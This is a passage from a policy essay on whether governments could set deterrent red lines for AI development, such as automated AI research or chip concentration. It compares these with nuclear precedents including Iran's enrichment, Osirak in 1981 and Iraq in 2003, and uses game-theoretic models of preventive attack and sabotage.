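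The two statements can both be true. AI could be doing much of the research while progress keeps its old pace, for instance if the remaining problems are harder. Three of the four models also came out after Argon, so Kavukcuoglu had more recent results to talk about. "Self-improvement" in the interview also covers AI that helps people design and debug a model, which Hendrycks and Khoja would not count as recursion. But an intelligence analyst in Beijing judging whether Google was nearing a red line could have used the October report to say no or the November interview to say yes.

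The 88 percent figure looks a little like an enrichment level. A government could declare that it would not tolerate a rival whose AI needed human help with fewer than, say, 10 percent of code changes. But only the company can measure this share, and it decides what counts as a change and as help. A thousand trivial corrections could outweigh one important discovery in the total. The figure also doesn't show how much faster research would go at 10 percent than at 88, whereas the difference in separative work between 60 and 90 percent enriched uranium can be calculated.

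A line at zero human involvement would be clearer but easy to avoid. A company could have one employee approve each step without understanding it. Pakistan did something comparable when it kept the parts of its bombs in separate places so that it had no assembled weapon. If Google always keeps a human in charge, it will never cross such a line, however fast its AI improves.

### What AI researchers think of red lines

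Field and colleagues interviewed 25 AI researchers about the idea in August and September 2025, for 40 to 60 minutes each. They had invited 182. Seven of the 25 worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were in universities, and the rest came from industry and nonprofits. Field defined a red line as a limit that should bring a big response from developers or governments if crossed, so the term covers more than threats of attack.

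Twenty of the 25 researchers named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Those at the companies were more likely to see a clear path to it, while academics more often expected major obstacles. Although most agreed about the danger, the researchers were split over whether red lines were a good idea, and even supporters saw difficulties.

One difficulty was defining the line. A forecaster at a nonprofit said that the more concrete a red line is, the more "decoupled" it becomes from the risk that worries people. Enrichment has a mild version of this problem, since Iran could respect a limit of 90 percent while its stock at 60 percent grew. The problem is much worse for AI, because no concrete measure starts out closely tied to the danger. Self-improvement is also hard to define when ordinary software tools already help make AI programs run faster.

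Others doubted that anyone could check compliance without intolerable surveillance, or worried that a line might block useful work if governments set it too early and would be useless if they set it too late. A researcher at one company thought that any threshold chosen then would look "pretty silly" later, because AI might pass it without much happening. A former company researcher was more favorable, calling a red line "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". Schelling preferred simple limits for much the same reason.

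Almost all the researchers favoured more transparency, such as requiring companies to report how far they have automated their research. This would provide some of the measurements that any red line needs, but a government that wants to make a threat would still need the red line itself.

The sample was small and not random, so the study can't show what AI researchers in general believe. One person developed the categories, and an AI model sorted the answers for the counts. The interviews are more than a year old. In one of them, a professor suggested that a model able to write 10,000 lines of correct code would be a milestone. AI now writes most of Google's production code, so models have very probably passed that milestone, but no government recorded when. Hardly anyone noticed when Iran crossed Netanyahu's 2012 line either, but an analyst could work out the date afterwards from the IAEA's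 reports.

### Three conditions, and an earlier line

Abecassis sets out what a red line has to do if it is to deter anyone:

- A rival cannot do the unwanted thing without crossing the line.
- Others can monitor the line.
- The government that draws it can communicate it clearly.

Automated AI research meets the first condition fairly well if it is the only practical route to AI that could dominate other states. Hendrycks calls it the most credible route, which is a weaker claim. The larger problem is that it comes so late. Abecassis compares the short distance between acceptable software development and a decisive weapon to a short breakout time, and thinks governments could not monitor and react fast enough. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that, in most projections, such research would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to act. Both sides are forecasting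 something that has not happened.

Abecassis thinks the second condition fails because a foreign government would have to follow progress inside a company from a distance, and even the company struggles to judge that progress. The third condition is hard to meet because AI's help to researchers grows smoothly. A rival can keep taking small steps, none of which clearly crosses the line, as Iran did with its stockpile.

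He considers moving the line back to the abilities that would make automated research possible. But these abilities come with general progress. A company that trains a better programming model for its customers also gets a better AI researcher, so the line would have to cover much of the ordinary business of AI companies.

Abecassis would therefore place the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. A line there meets the second and third conditions far better. Cottier and Bye's work on Horinger shows that outsiders can monitor large sites, and a threshold of 16 or 100,000 H100-equivalents is easy to state. The line meets the first condition as long as advanced AI needs a lot of chips. That was still true of R1, but it becomes less true as algorithms improve.

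Arms controllers know the drawback of an early line from the demand that Iran stop all enrichment. An early line is easier to monitor than one close to the weapon, but it forbids much more lawful and useful activity, so other states are less likely to accept it or to support an attack to enforce it. Abecassis concedes that an early line would delay some of the benefits of AI. MIRI, which wants to stop frontier development anyway, considers that delay worthwhile. But a government that wants its own companies to keep building data centres would have to justify treating a rival's data centres as a cause for war.

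### AGI

Hendrycks and Khoja agree with their critics that threatening to sabotage a rival over "vacuous thresholds like 'AGI'" would not effectively shape the rival's expectations. The RAND essays illustrate the problem, because their editors let each contributor define the term. Karl Mueller's definition requires a system that can improve itself without human help. Vaynman and Volpe's requires one that matches or surpasses people at most economically valuable work, and does not mention self-improvement. A system could meet one definition years before the other. A company seeking investors might also announce AGI early, and a government that feared sabotage might deny having it.

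People also disagree about when AGI will come. In the same collection, published in September 2025, Miles Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people. Vaynman and Volpe thought AGI could come in the early to mid-2030s, and Mueller did not expect it before the 2030s. Sarah Kreps estimated that it was 15 to 30 years away, which would be roughly 2040 to 2055.

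Breakout estimates were never exact either, but analysts all divided a known amount of enrichment work by an estimated capacity. They could therefore trace their disagreements to particular inputs, and a better measurement would have brought their estimates closer together.

Forecasters know a fair amount about the capacity available for building AGI, but very little about how much work it would take. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists about 400 open research questions, including how long a country would need to build a data centre or reach a particular level of AI ability. Epoch AI's timeline for Horinger helps answer the data centre question, but nobody has a figure like 5,200 SWU for the work needed to reach a given level of ability.

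A breakout time also differs from an AGI date because it describes what Iran could have done, while an AGI date is a guess about what companies will achieve when they are already trying as hard as they can. A government could tell Iran not to begin the final step, but leading AI companies are already working toward AGI, and no one can say how many steps are left.

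## Does the lack of a marker make an attack less likely or more?

Governments that fear a rival's AI have no marker comparable to an enrichment level or breakout time, and researchers disagree about whether this makes an attack more or less likely. Some expect leaders to hold back because no particular moment stands out as the time to strike. Others expect more attacks because neither side can tell what is safe and frightened governments tend to assume the worst.

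### The threat behind MAIM

Much of the argument began as a reply to MAIM. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang reason that a state with sole control of superintelligence (AI that surpasses people in nearly every field) could dominate all others, and that a state that lost control of such an AI would endanger everyone. They expect rivals who fear either outcome to sabotage the project before it gets that far. This could range from covert interference with training runs to physical attacks on data centres.

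Hendrycks and Khoja want governments to make this impulse more orderly. States would set out increasingly severe responses, discuss their red lines, and let each other verify what their data centres were doing. They would also avoid fortifying AI projects so heavily that rivals became alarmed. A government that knew its project was visible and vulnerable would have less reason to seek dominance.

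MAIM's name recalls mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War standoff in which each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack. But under MAIM, a state threatens a preventive attack over something that might happen, rather than retaliation for something that has. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, point out that a nuclear launch is unmistakable. AI advances in small steps, so China would have no obvious point at which to decide that the United States had gone too far.

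### Reasons to wait

A leader who weighs only costs and benefits will attack if

probability of the danger × harm it would do > cost of attacking

In the earlier invented example about Iran, a rival's bomb would do 300 units of harm and a war to prevent it would do 100. The leader should attack only if he is more than one third sure the bomb is coming. Anything that makes him less sure, or makes the attack more harmful, is a reason to wait.

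The RAND political scientist Michael Mazarr thinks AI makes an attack less likely in some ways and more likely in others. In his February 2026 essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he doubts that intelligence about a rival's AI could be reliable enough to justify starting a war, partly because there is "no obvious threshold at which to launch an attack". He also thinks neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. That may overstate the attacker's task, since companies train their leading models in a small number of very large data centres, but destroying those would still mean bombing the homeland of a nuclear power.

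Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge unevenly, through many small steps. AI might transform programming years before it transforms biology, where discoveries need slow testing. Factories would take time to turn new designs into weapons. Leaders would then never face a day when waiting until tomorrow meant defeat. Mazarr adds that Chinese experts, by most accounts, see the competition as gradual and think that putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. But he accepts that this could change "if a single, profound threshold emerged". On his account, a clear marker could make an attack more likely, because reaching it could cause leaders to panic.

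Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, also consider war unlikely. They worked through three scenarios in which fear of a shift in power might lead a state to attack, and judged the probability low in absolute terms. Jack Clark, in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter by one of Anthropic's founders, quotes the four variables in a later version of their study:

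- the kind of shift in power that leaders expect
- how well an attack would work
- what it would cost
- whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable anyway

None of these is a threshold, so a state could attack without one if its leaders expected a large enough shift in power and small enough losses from war. Burdette and Demelash consider an attack most likely when leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, that the change will be rapid, and that whoever develops it first will stay ahead.

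There is some evidence that such beliefs matter. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes exercises that RAND ran on how the US government might respond to AGI. Participants who thought AGI would give the first country to build it a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. Officials would normally use those procedures to ask whether the intelligence was good enough and what the allies thought, so the people most inclined to act would also have removed some of the restraints that Mazarr relies on. However, a role-playing exercise is only weak evidence of what a president would do.

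### Two ways to be wrong

Arnold makes the opposite case in AI Frontiers. A state watching a rival's AI can raise an alarm over something harmless (a false positive), as in his example of the cloud computing chips, or miss something dangerous (a false negative), such as a new model design that puts the rival far ahead.

Nuclear inspectors face both errors too, and the particles enriched to 84 percent at Fordow could have led to a false positive. Arnold thinks AI makes the errors harder to avoid, for four reasons. Chips and data centres are unreliable signs of progress. A breakthrough could come faster than spies can report it. Many laboratories are working at once, often at several sites. Spying is itself provocative, because whoever steals a laboratory's plans to gauge its progress can also use them to catch up. A government might also spread false information to make its own AI look weaker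 than it is.

Leaders who think a false negative would mean permanent domination by a rival will accept many false positives to avoid one. Suppose they put the harm of a false negative at 3,000 units instead of 300, and the harm of a war is still 100. By the rule above, they should attack once they are about 3 percent sure. Better intelligence would help only if it could bring their suspicion below 3 percent, and it is hard to imagine evidence about a secretive foreign laboratory that could do that.

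Arnold also fears a spiral in which each side worries that its rival will think it is close to superintelligence and attack, and so concludes that it should attack first. This resembles the fear of a nuclear first strike less than he suggests. A nuclear first strike might destroy the missiles that would otherwise hit the attacker, but bombing a rival's data centres leaves its missiles and hackers in place and gives it a strong reason to use them. A government that fears an attack seems more likely to hide its AI or speed up its work than to strike first.

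Sarah Kreps, in the RAND essays by Kreps and colleagues, sees the danger in the long period before AGI, when states are unsure of each other's abilities, intentions and limits. She compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union stumbled through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She would shorten the period by developing AGI faster, with enough openness for governments to follow each other's progress. But Burdette and Demelash count the expectation of rapid change among the beliefs they think would make an attack more likely. A faster race would shorten the time in which leaders could misread each other, but it would also give them more reason to fear each other's progress.

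### The same authors on both sides

In March 2025 Mazarr and two RAND colleagues, Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller, published an early critique of MAIM. They said a threat to attack was not credible, for much the same reasons Mazarr gave a year later. But they also warned that because nobody would know when a rival had become dangerous, each side would watch the other with an intensity "verging on paranoia". In a passage that Mazarr quotes, they said this could lead to "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

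These two objections conflict. If nobody believes the threat, nobody needs to stay ready to strike. RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, a summary republished in Argentina, says that uncertainty about AGI might make the pressure for preventive action especially powerful, but might also discourage leaders from taking great risks while they cannot tell how large or how close the danger is.

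The claims fit together better if they describe different governments. A government with no plan to attack needs a reason to start, and without a marker it will struggle to find one that persuades its generals, its allies and its public. A government that has already adopted a policy like MAIM has settled whether to attack and is only deciding when. It has to reconsider the timing after every ambiguous report, with no agreed line to justify waiting.

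A government that launched a missile strike on a data centre would have to explain it publicly, and a line that other governments recognised would help it do so. The lack of such a marker therefore does much more to prevent a missile strike than to prevent sabotage that nobody can trace, which needs no public explanation.

Mazarr and Arnold still disagree over how leaders behave when they are unsure. Mazarr expects them to look at AI's slow, uneven progress and calm down, while Arnold expects them to think about the worst case. Mueller, who helped write the hair-trigger warning, says in his own RAND essay that leaders' beliefs about AGI will matter more for deterrence than how close it really is. If so, Mazarr could be right about the technology but wrong about the risk of war.

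### Can a vague threat deter?

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that deterrence does not need a precise line fixed in advance. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have never said how destructive, yet no rival has taken down the American power grid. People also mostly obey laws that rely on vague words such as "reasonable".

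Vagueness has one clear advantage. Mueller notes that an opponent can safely go right up to a precise red line, as Iran did when it stopped at 60 percent enrichment.

Neither of their examples fits AI very well. A foreign government knows that blacking out the United States would cross the line, wherever it is, and gives up little by not doing it. An AI company can't be as sure about its next model, and it would lose a lot of business by not training it. Vague laws work because a court can decide what "reasonable" means in a particular case and both parties have to accept the ruling, but no court could do that for the United States and China.

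The cyberattack example may count against MAIM. Wildeford and Delaney cite a similar threat in the 2018 US nuclear posture review as evidence that the United States could deter sabotage of its AI. If fear of a nuclear response keeps China from attacking the US power grid, it might also keep China from attacking US data centres, and China's threat to sabotage them would then not be very credible. Wildeford and Delaney add that the world regards training AI as normal and firing missiles at data centres as outrageous. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that norms will change as governments understand the danger.

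Hendrycks and Khoja propose two remedies for the vagueness that remains. Governments can keep talking, so that each learns how the other would react to a particular development. If talking fails, they can use early, limited sabotage to show a rival that it has crossed a line. Hendrycks and Khoja compared MAIM to the "ongoing US preemption of Iran's nuclear-development efforts" in September 2025, three months after the first bombing campaign.

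Iran's history gives little support to the second remedy. Iran responded to the killing of Fakhrizadeh and the explosion at Natanz by enriching further. If somebody meant these attacks as a message to stop, Iran either misunderstood it or chose to defy it. Hendrycks and Khoja could reply that nobody had told Iran which step each attack was punishing. That is fair, but it implies that sabotage can't communicate a line unless someone has already explained most of it in words.

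Iran also had no nuclear weapons and only a few enrichment plants. The United States could bomb the plants without risking its own cities, which would not be true of bombing data centres in China. And MAIM is supposed to be mutual, whereas Iran could never threaten American enrichment plants.

Defences pose a harder problem. Hendrycks and Khoja write that if a rival fortifies its AI projects and refuses to be open about them, other states will have "ample confirmation" of its belligerent intentions. But many of MAIM's critics recommend fortifying AI projects. Mazarr wants the United States to disperse, conceal and harden its AI infrastructure, while formally promising not to attack China's. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also want to make American AI more resilient, so that the country could withstand whatever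 happened on the way to AGI. Under MAIM, a government that followed this advice purely to protect itself would look like one preparing to take over the world.

Hendrycks and Khoja also complain that their critics blame MAIM for dangers that any race to superintelligence would create. They have a point about poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs, which would worry governments even if no one had written about MAIM. But the hair-trigger objection concerns what happens when governments adopt preventive attack as a standing policy.

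### Osirak, 1981

States have launched preventive attacks without an enrichment level to cite. On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a research reactor that France was building for Iraq near Baghdad. Israel feared that Iraq would use it to make plutonium for a bomb. IAEA inspectors had not found Iraq breaking its safeguards agreement, and experts still disagree about how useful the reactor would have been to a weapons programme.

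Israel had a deadline, though not a breakout estimate like the later ones for Iran. The reactor was due to start operating within months, and the Israeli government said it had to bomb it before then because a later strike could spread radioactive material over Baghdad. Starting a reactor is one of Schelling's limits of kind, and outsiders could tell roughly when it would happen.

Israel used the deadline to decide when to attack, but the deadline did not persuade others that the attack was right. The UN Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned it. Iraq then expanded a secret programme to enrich uranium, which inspectors uncovered only after the Gulf War of 1991.

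AI may have a comparable deadline at the end of a training run. Until then, destroying the data centre could destroy the model. Afterwards the developer can copy the model onto a few storage drives and keep them anywhere, so an attacker would do better to strike before the run ends. But Israel could see the reactor being built, whereas a foreign government would probably not know which training run to worry about or when it would finish.

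### Iraq, 2003

The American invasion of Iraq in March 2003 is the more worrying precedent. According to a RAND study of preventive attack, the United States had changed its security strategy to focus on terrorists and the states that might arm them, and had promised to strike potential enemies before they attacked. George W. Bush's administration said Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme.

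Iraq had no stock of bomb material to measure. In October 2002 American intelligence agencies judged that it had no nuclear weapon but would probably get one within the decade if nobody stopped it. They thought it might need only several months to a year to make one if it obtained the material abroad. A month earlier, Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, had explained why the administration would not wait for certainty: "We don't want the smoking gun to be a mushroom cloud."

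Inspectors returned to Iraq that November. On 7 March 2003 the head of the IAEA told the Security Council that they had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. The invasion began less than two weeks after that. American investigators later concluded that Iraq had ended the programme in 1991.

The 2003 invasion of Iraq was a false positive, even though inspectors were in the country. Iraq had hidden its enrichment work from inspectors before 1991, so American officials took the lack of evidence as a sign that it was hiding something again. Without a marker, American leaders still justified the war to their public by arguing that the danger was too great to wait for proof.

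They were less successful abroad. France, Germany and Russia opposed the war, and the Security Council did not authorise it, but Britain, Australia and Poland sent troops. The United States lost the support of some allies because it lacked a convincing measurement, as Mazarr's argument would predict, but it still invaded.

### Attacking on suspicion

In *Known Unknowns* (2014), the political scientists Debs and Monteiro modeled wars like this one. In earlier theories, a large and rapid shift in power, such as one from economic growth, was enough to cause a preventive war. Debs and Monteiro pointed out that most such shifts come from a state's own decision to invest in weapons, so a state that expects to be attacked for investing can choose not to invest.

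Their model has two states, a target that chooses whether to arm and a deterrer that can attack it. The target's weapons take time to have any effect, so the deterrer has time to attack first. If the deterrer always discovers arming, there is peace, because the target knows that arming would bring a war before the weapons were ready. If the deterrer might miss the signs, the target may be tempted to arm in secret and present the result as an accomplished fact. The deterrer knows this, so it may attack without conclusive evidence.

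This simplified example uses invented numbers and leaves out the bargaining in the original. A weapon adds 50 to the target's payoff, building it subtracts 10, and being attacked subtracts 100. For the deterrer, the target's weapon would subtract 300 and a war would subtract 100. If the deterrer sees clear evidence of a weapon, it attacks.

Suppose the deterrer would catch a weapons programme 80 percent of the time and attacks only when it does. Building is then worth

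0.2 × 50 − 0.8 × 100 − 10 = −80

to the target, which stays peaceful. If the chance of being caught is only 20 percent, building is worth

0.8 × 50 − 0.2 × 100 − 10 = 10

and the target is tempted. But it can't build every time, because the deterrer would then attack every time, evidence or no evidence. Nor can the deterrer attack every time, because the target would then give up building and the attacks would be pointless. As in Myerson's game about ownership, the stable outcome has both sides choosing partly at random.

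| Chance of detection | Cost of war to the deterrer | How often the target builds | How often the deterrer attacks without evidence | Share of those attacks that hit a state building nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 percent | 100 | Never | Never | None |
| 20 percent | 100 | 38 percent | 50 percent | 67 percent |
| 20 percent | 30 | 12 percent | 50 percent | 90 percent |
| 20 percent | 400 | Always | Never | None |

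In the second row, two thirds of the attacks without evidence are mistakes. In the third, war would harm the deterrer less, so the target builds less often for fear of attack. But the deterrer now attacks when it sees only a 10 percent chance that the target is building, so nine in ten of its attacks without evidence are mistakes. Debs and Monteiro similarly find in the full model that the more effective preventive war is, the more likely a state is to launch one against a target that is not arming.

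Scholars dispute whether this model explains the Iraq war. In a debate on Duck of Minerva, a blog about international politics, David Lake welcomed the model as an important addition to theories of war but defended his own account of the invasion against the paper's criticism. William Spaniel, then a doctoral student, argued that imperfect information could not explain the war, because Saddam Hussein had taken credible steps to reopen negotiations just before the fighting began. The inspectors' report also suggests this, since a government whose only problem was uncertainty would have had good reason to let the inspections continue. The model shows how a rational government could attack an innocent state by mistake, but the Bush administration may have had other reasons for wanting to remove Saddam.

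### When both sides have nuclear weapons

Iraq could do little to retaliate against the United States, but China could destroy it. A war between the United States and China therefore belongs in the last row of the table, where fighting would harm the deterrer more than the weapon would. In that case, the deterrer does not attack even if it has proof, and the target keeps building.

Whether a state would risk an attack to stop a rival from getting AGI depends on whether its nuclear weapons would still deter that rival afterwards. The MAIM paper doubts that they would. James Fearon, in another of the essays by Kreps and colleagues, thinks that they would, because a state planning to destroy all its rival's nuclear weapons at once could never properly test the plan, and the rival could respond with decoys, random movements or new ways of delivering a bomb. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank,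 similarly argues that a state with AGI would still have to convert it into wealth, weapons and influence, and might fail. If they are right, coming second in the race would be bad for China or the United States but survivable, and neither would have a good reason to risk a nuclear war to prevent it.

Covert sabotage is different because it might have few downsides for the attacker. Suppose a cyberattack on a training run has a downside of 5 units, including the risk of discovery, and delays the rival enough to avert 50 units of harm. The attack is worthwhile if the attacker sees just over a 10 percent chance that the project is dangerous. Under this model, nuclear-armed rivals would rarely bomb each other's data centres but might often interfere with them, in many cases over projects that posed no special danger. Mueller adds that attacks small enough to conceal tend to have limited effects.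 Even so, the victim might misjudge who was responsible or how much worse the attacks would get, and respond with a larger one.

Other parts of Debs and Monteiro's model apply less well to AI. In the model, the target either arms or does not, so it can be innocent. The United States and China are both openly developing advanced AI, though each hides how far it has got, so neither could prove its innocence by letting inspectors confirm that it had no AI programme. Each is also both a target and a deterrer. A war can stop a weapons programme only if the attacker can destroy it, and a country that lost its data centres would still have its researchers and perhaps copies of its models.

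*Known Unknowns* also covers only uncertainty about whether a rival has secretly armed. *Peaceful Uncertainty* considers uncertainty about how far the balance of power will shift. It finds that states which treat their estimates as uncertain and keep revising them have less reason to fight than earlier models implied, and tests on past wars support this. Governments face both kinds of uncertainty with AI. Not knowing what a rival is hiding pushes them towards an attack, but they also have a reason to wait because they don't know how far it would shift the balance of power.

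The balance could change if one state got AGI first. Burdette and Demelash think a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. They may well be right, because a state with a monopoly would already know what the technology could do, while a state trying to prevent one would have to rely on a forecast. If the state with AGI also trusted it to protect against retaliation, which Fearon thinks would be unwise, war would again seem to carry little risk. That state would then be in much the same position as the United States was with Iraq in 2003, and could attack a rival that was nowhere near building an AGI.
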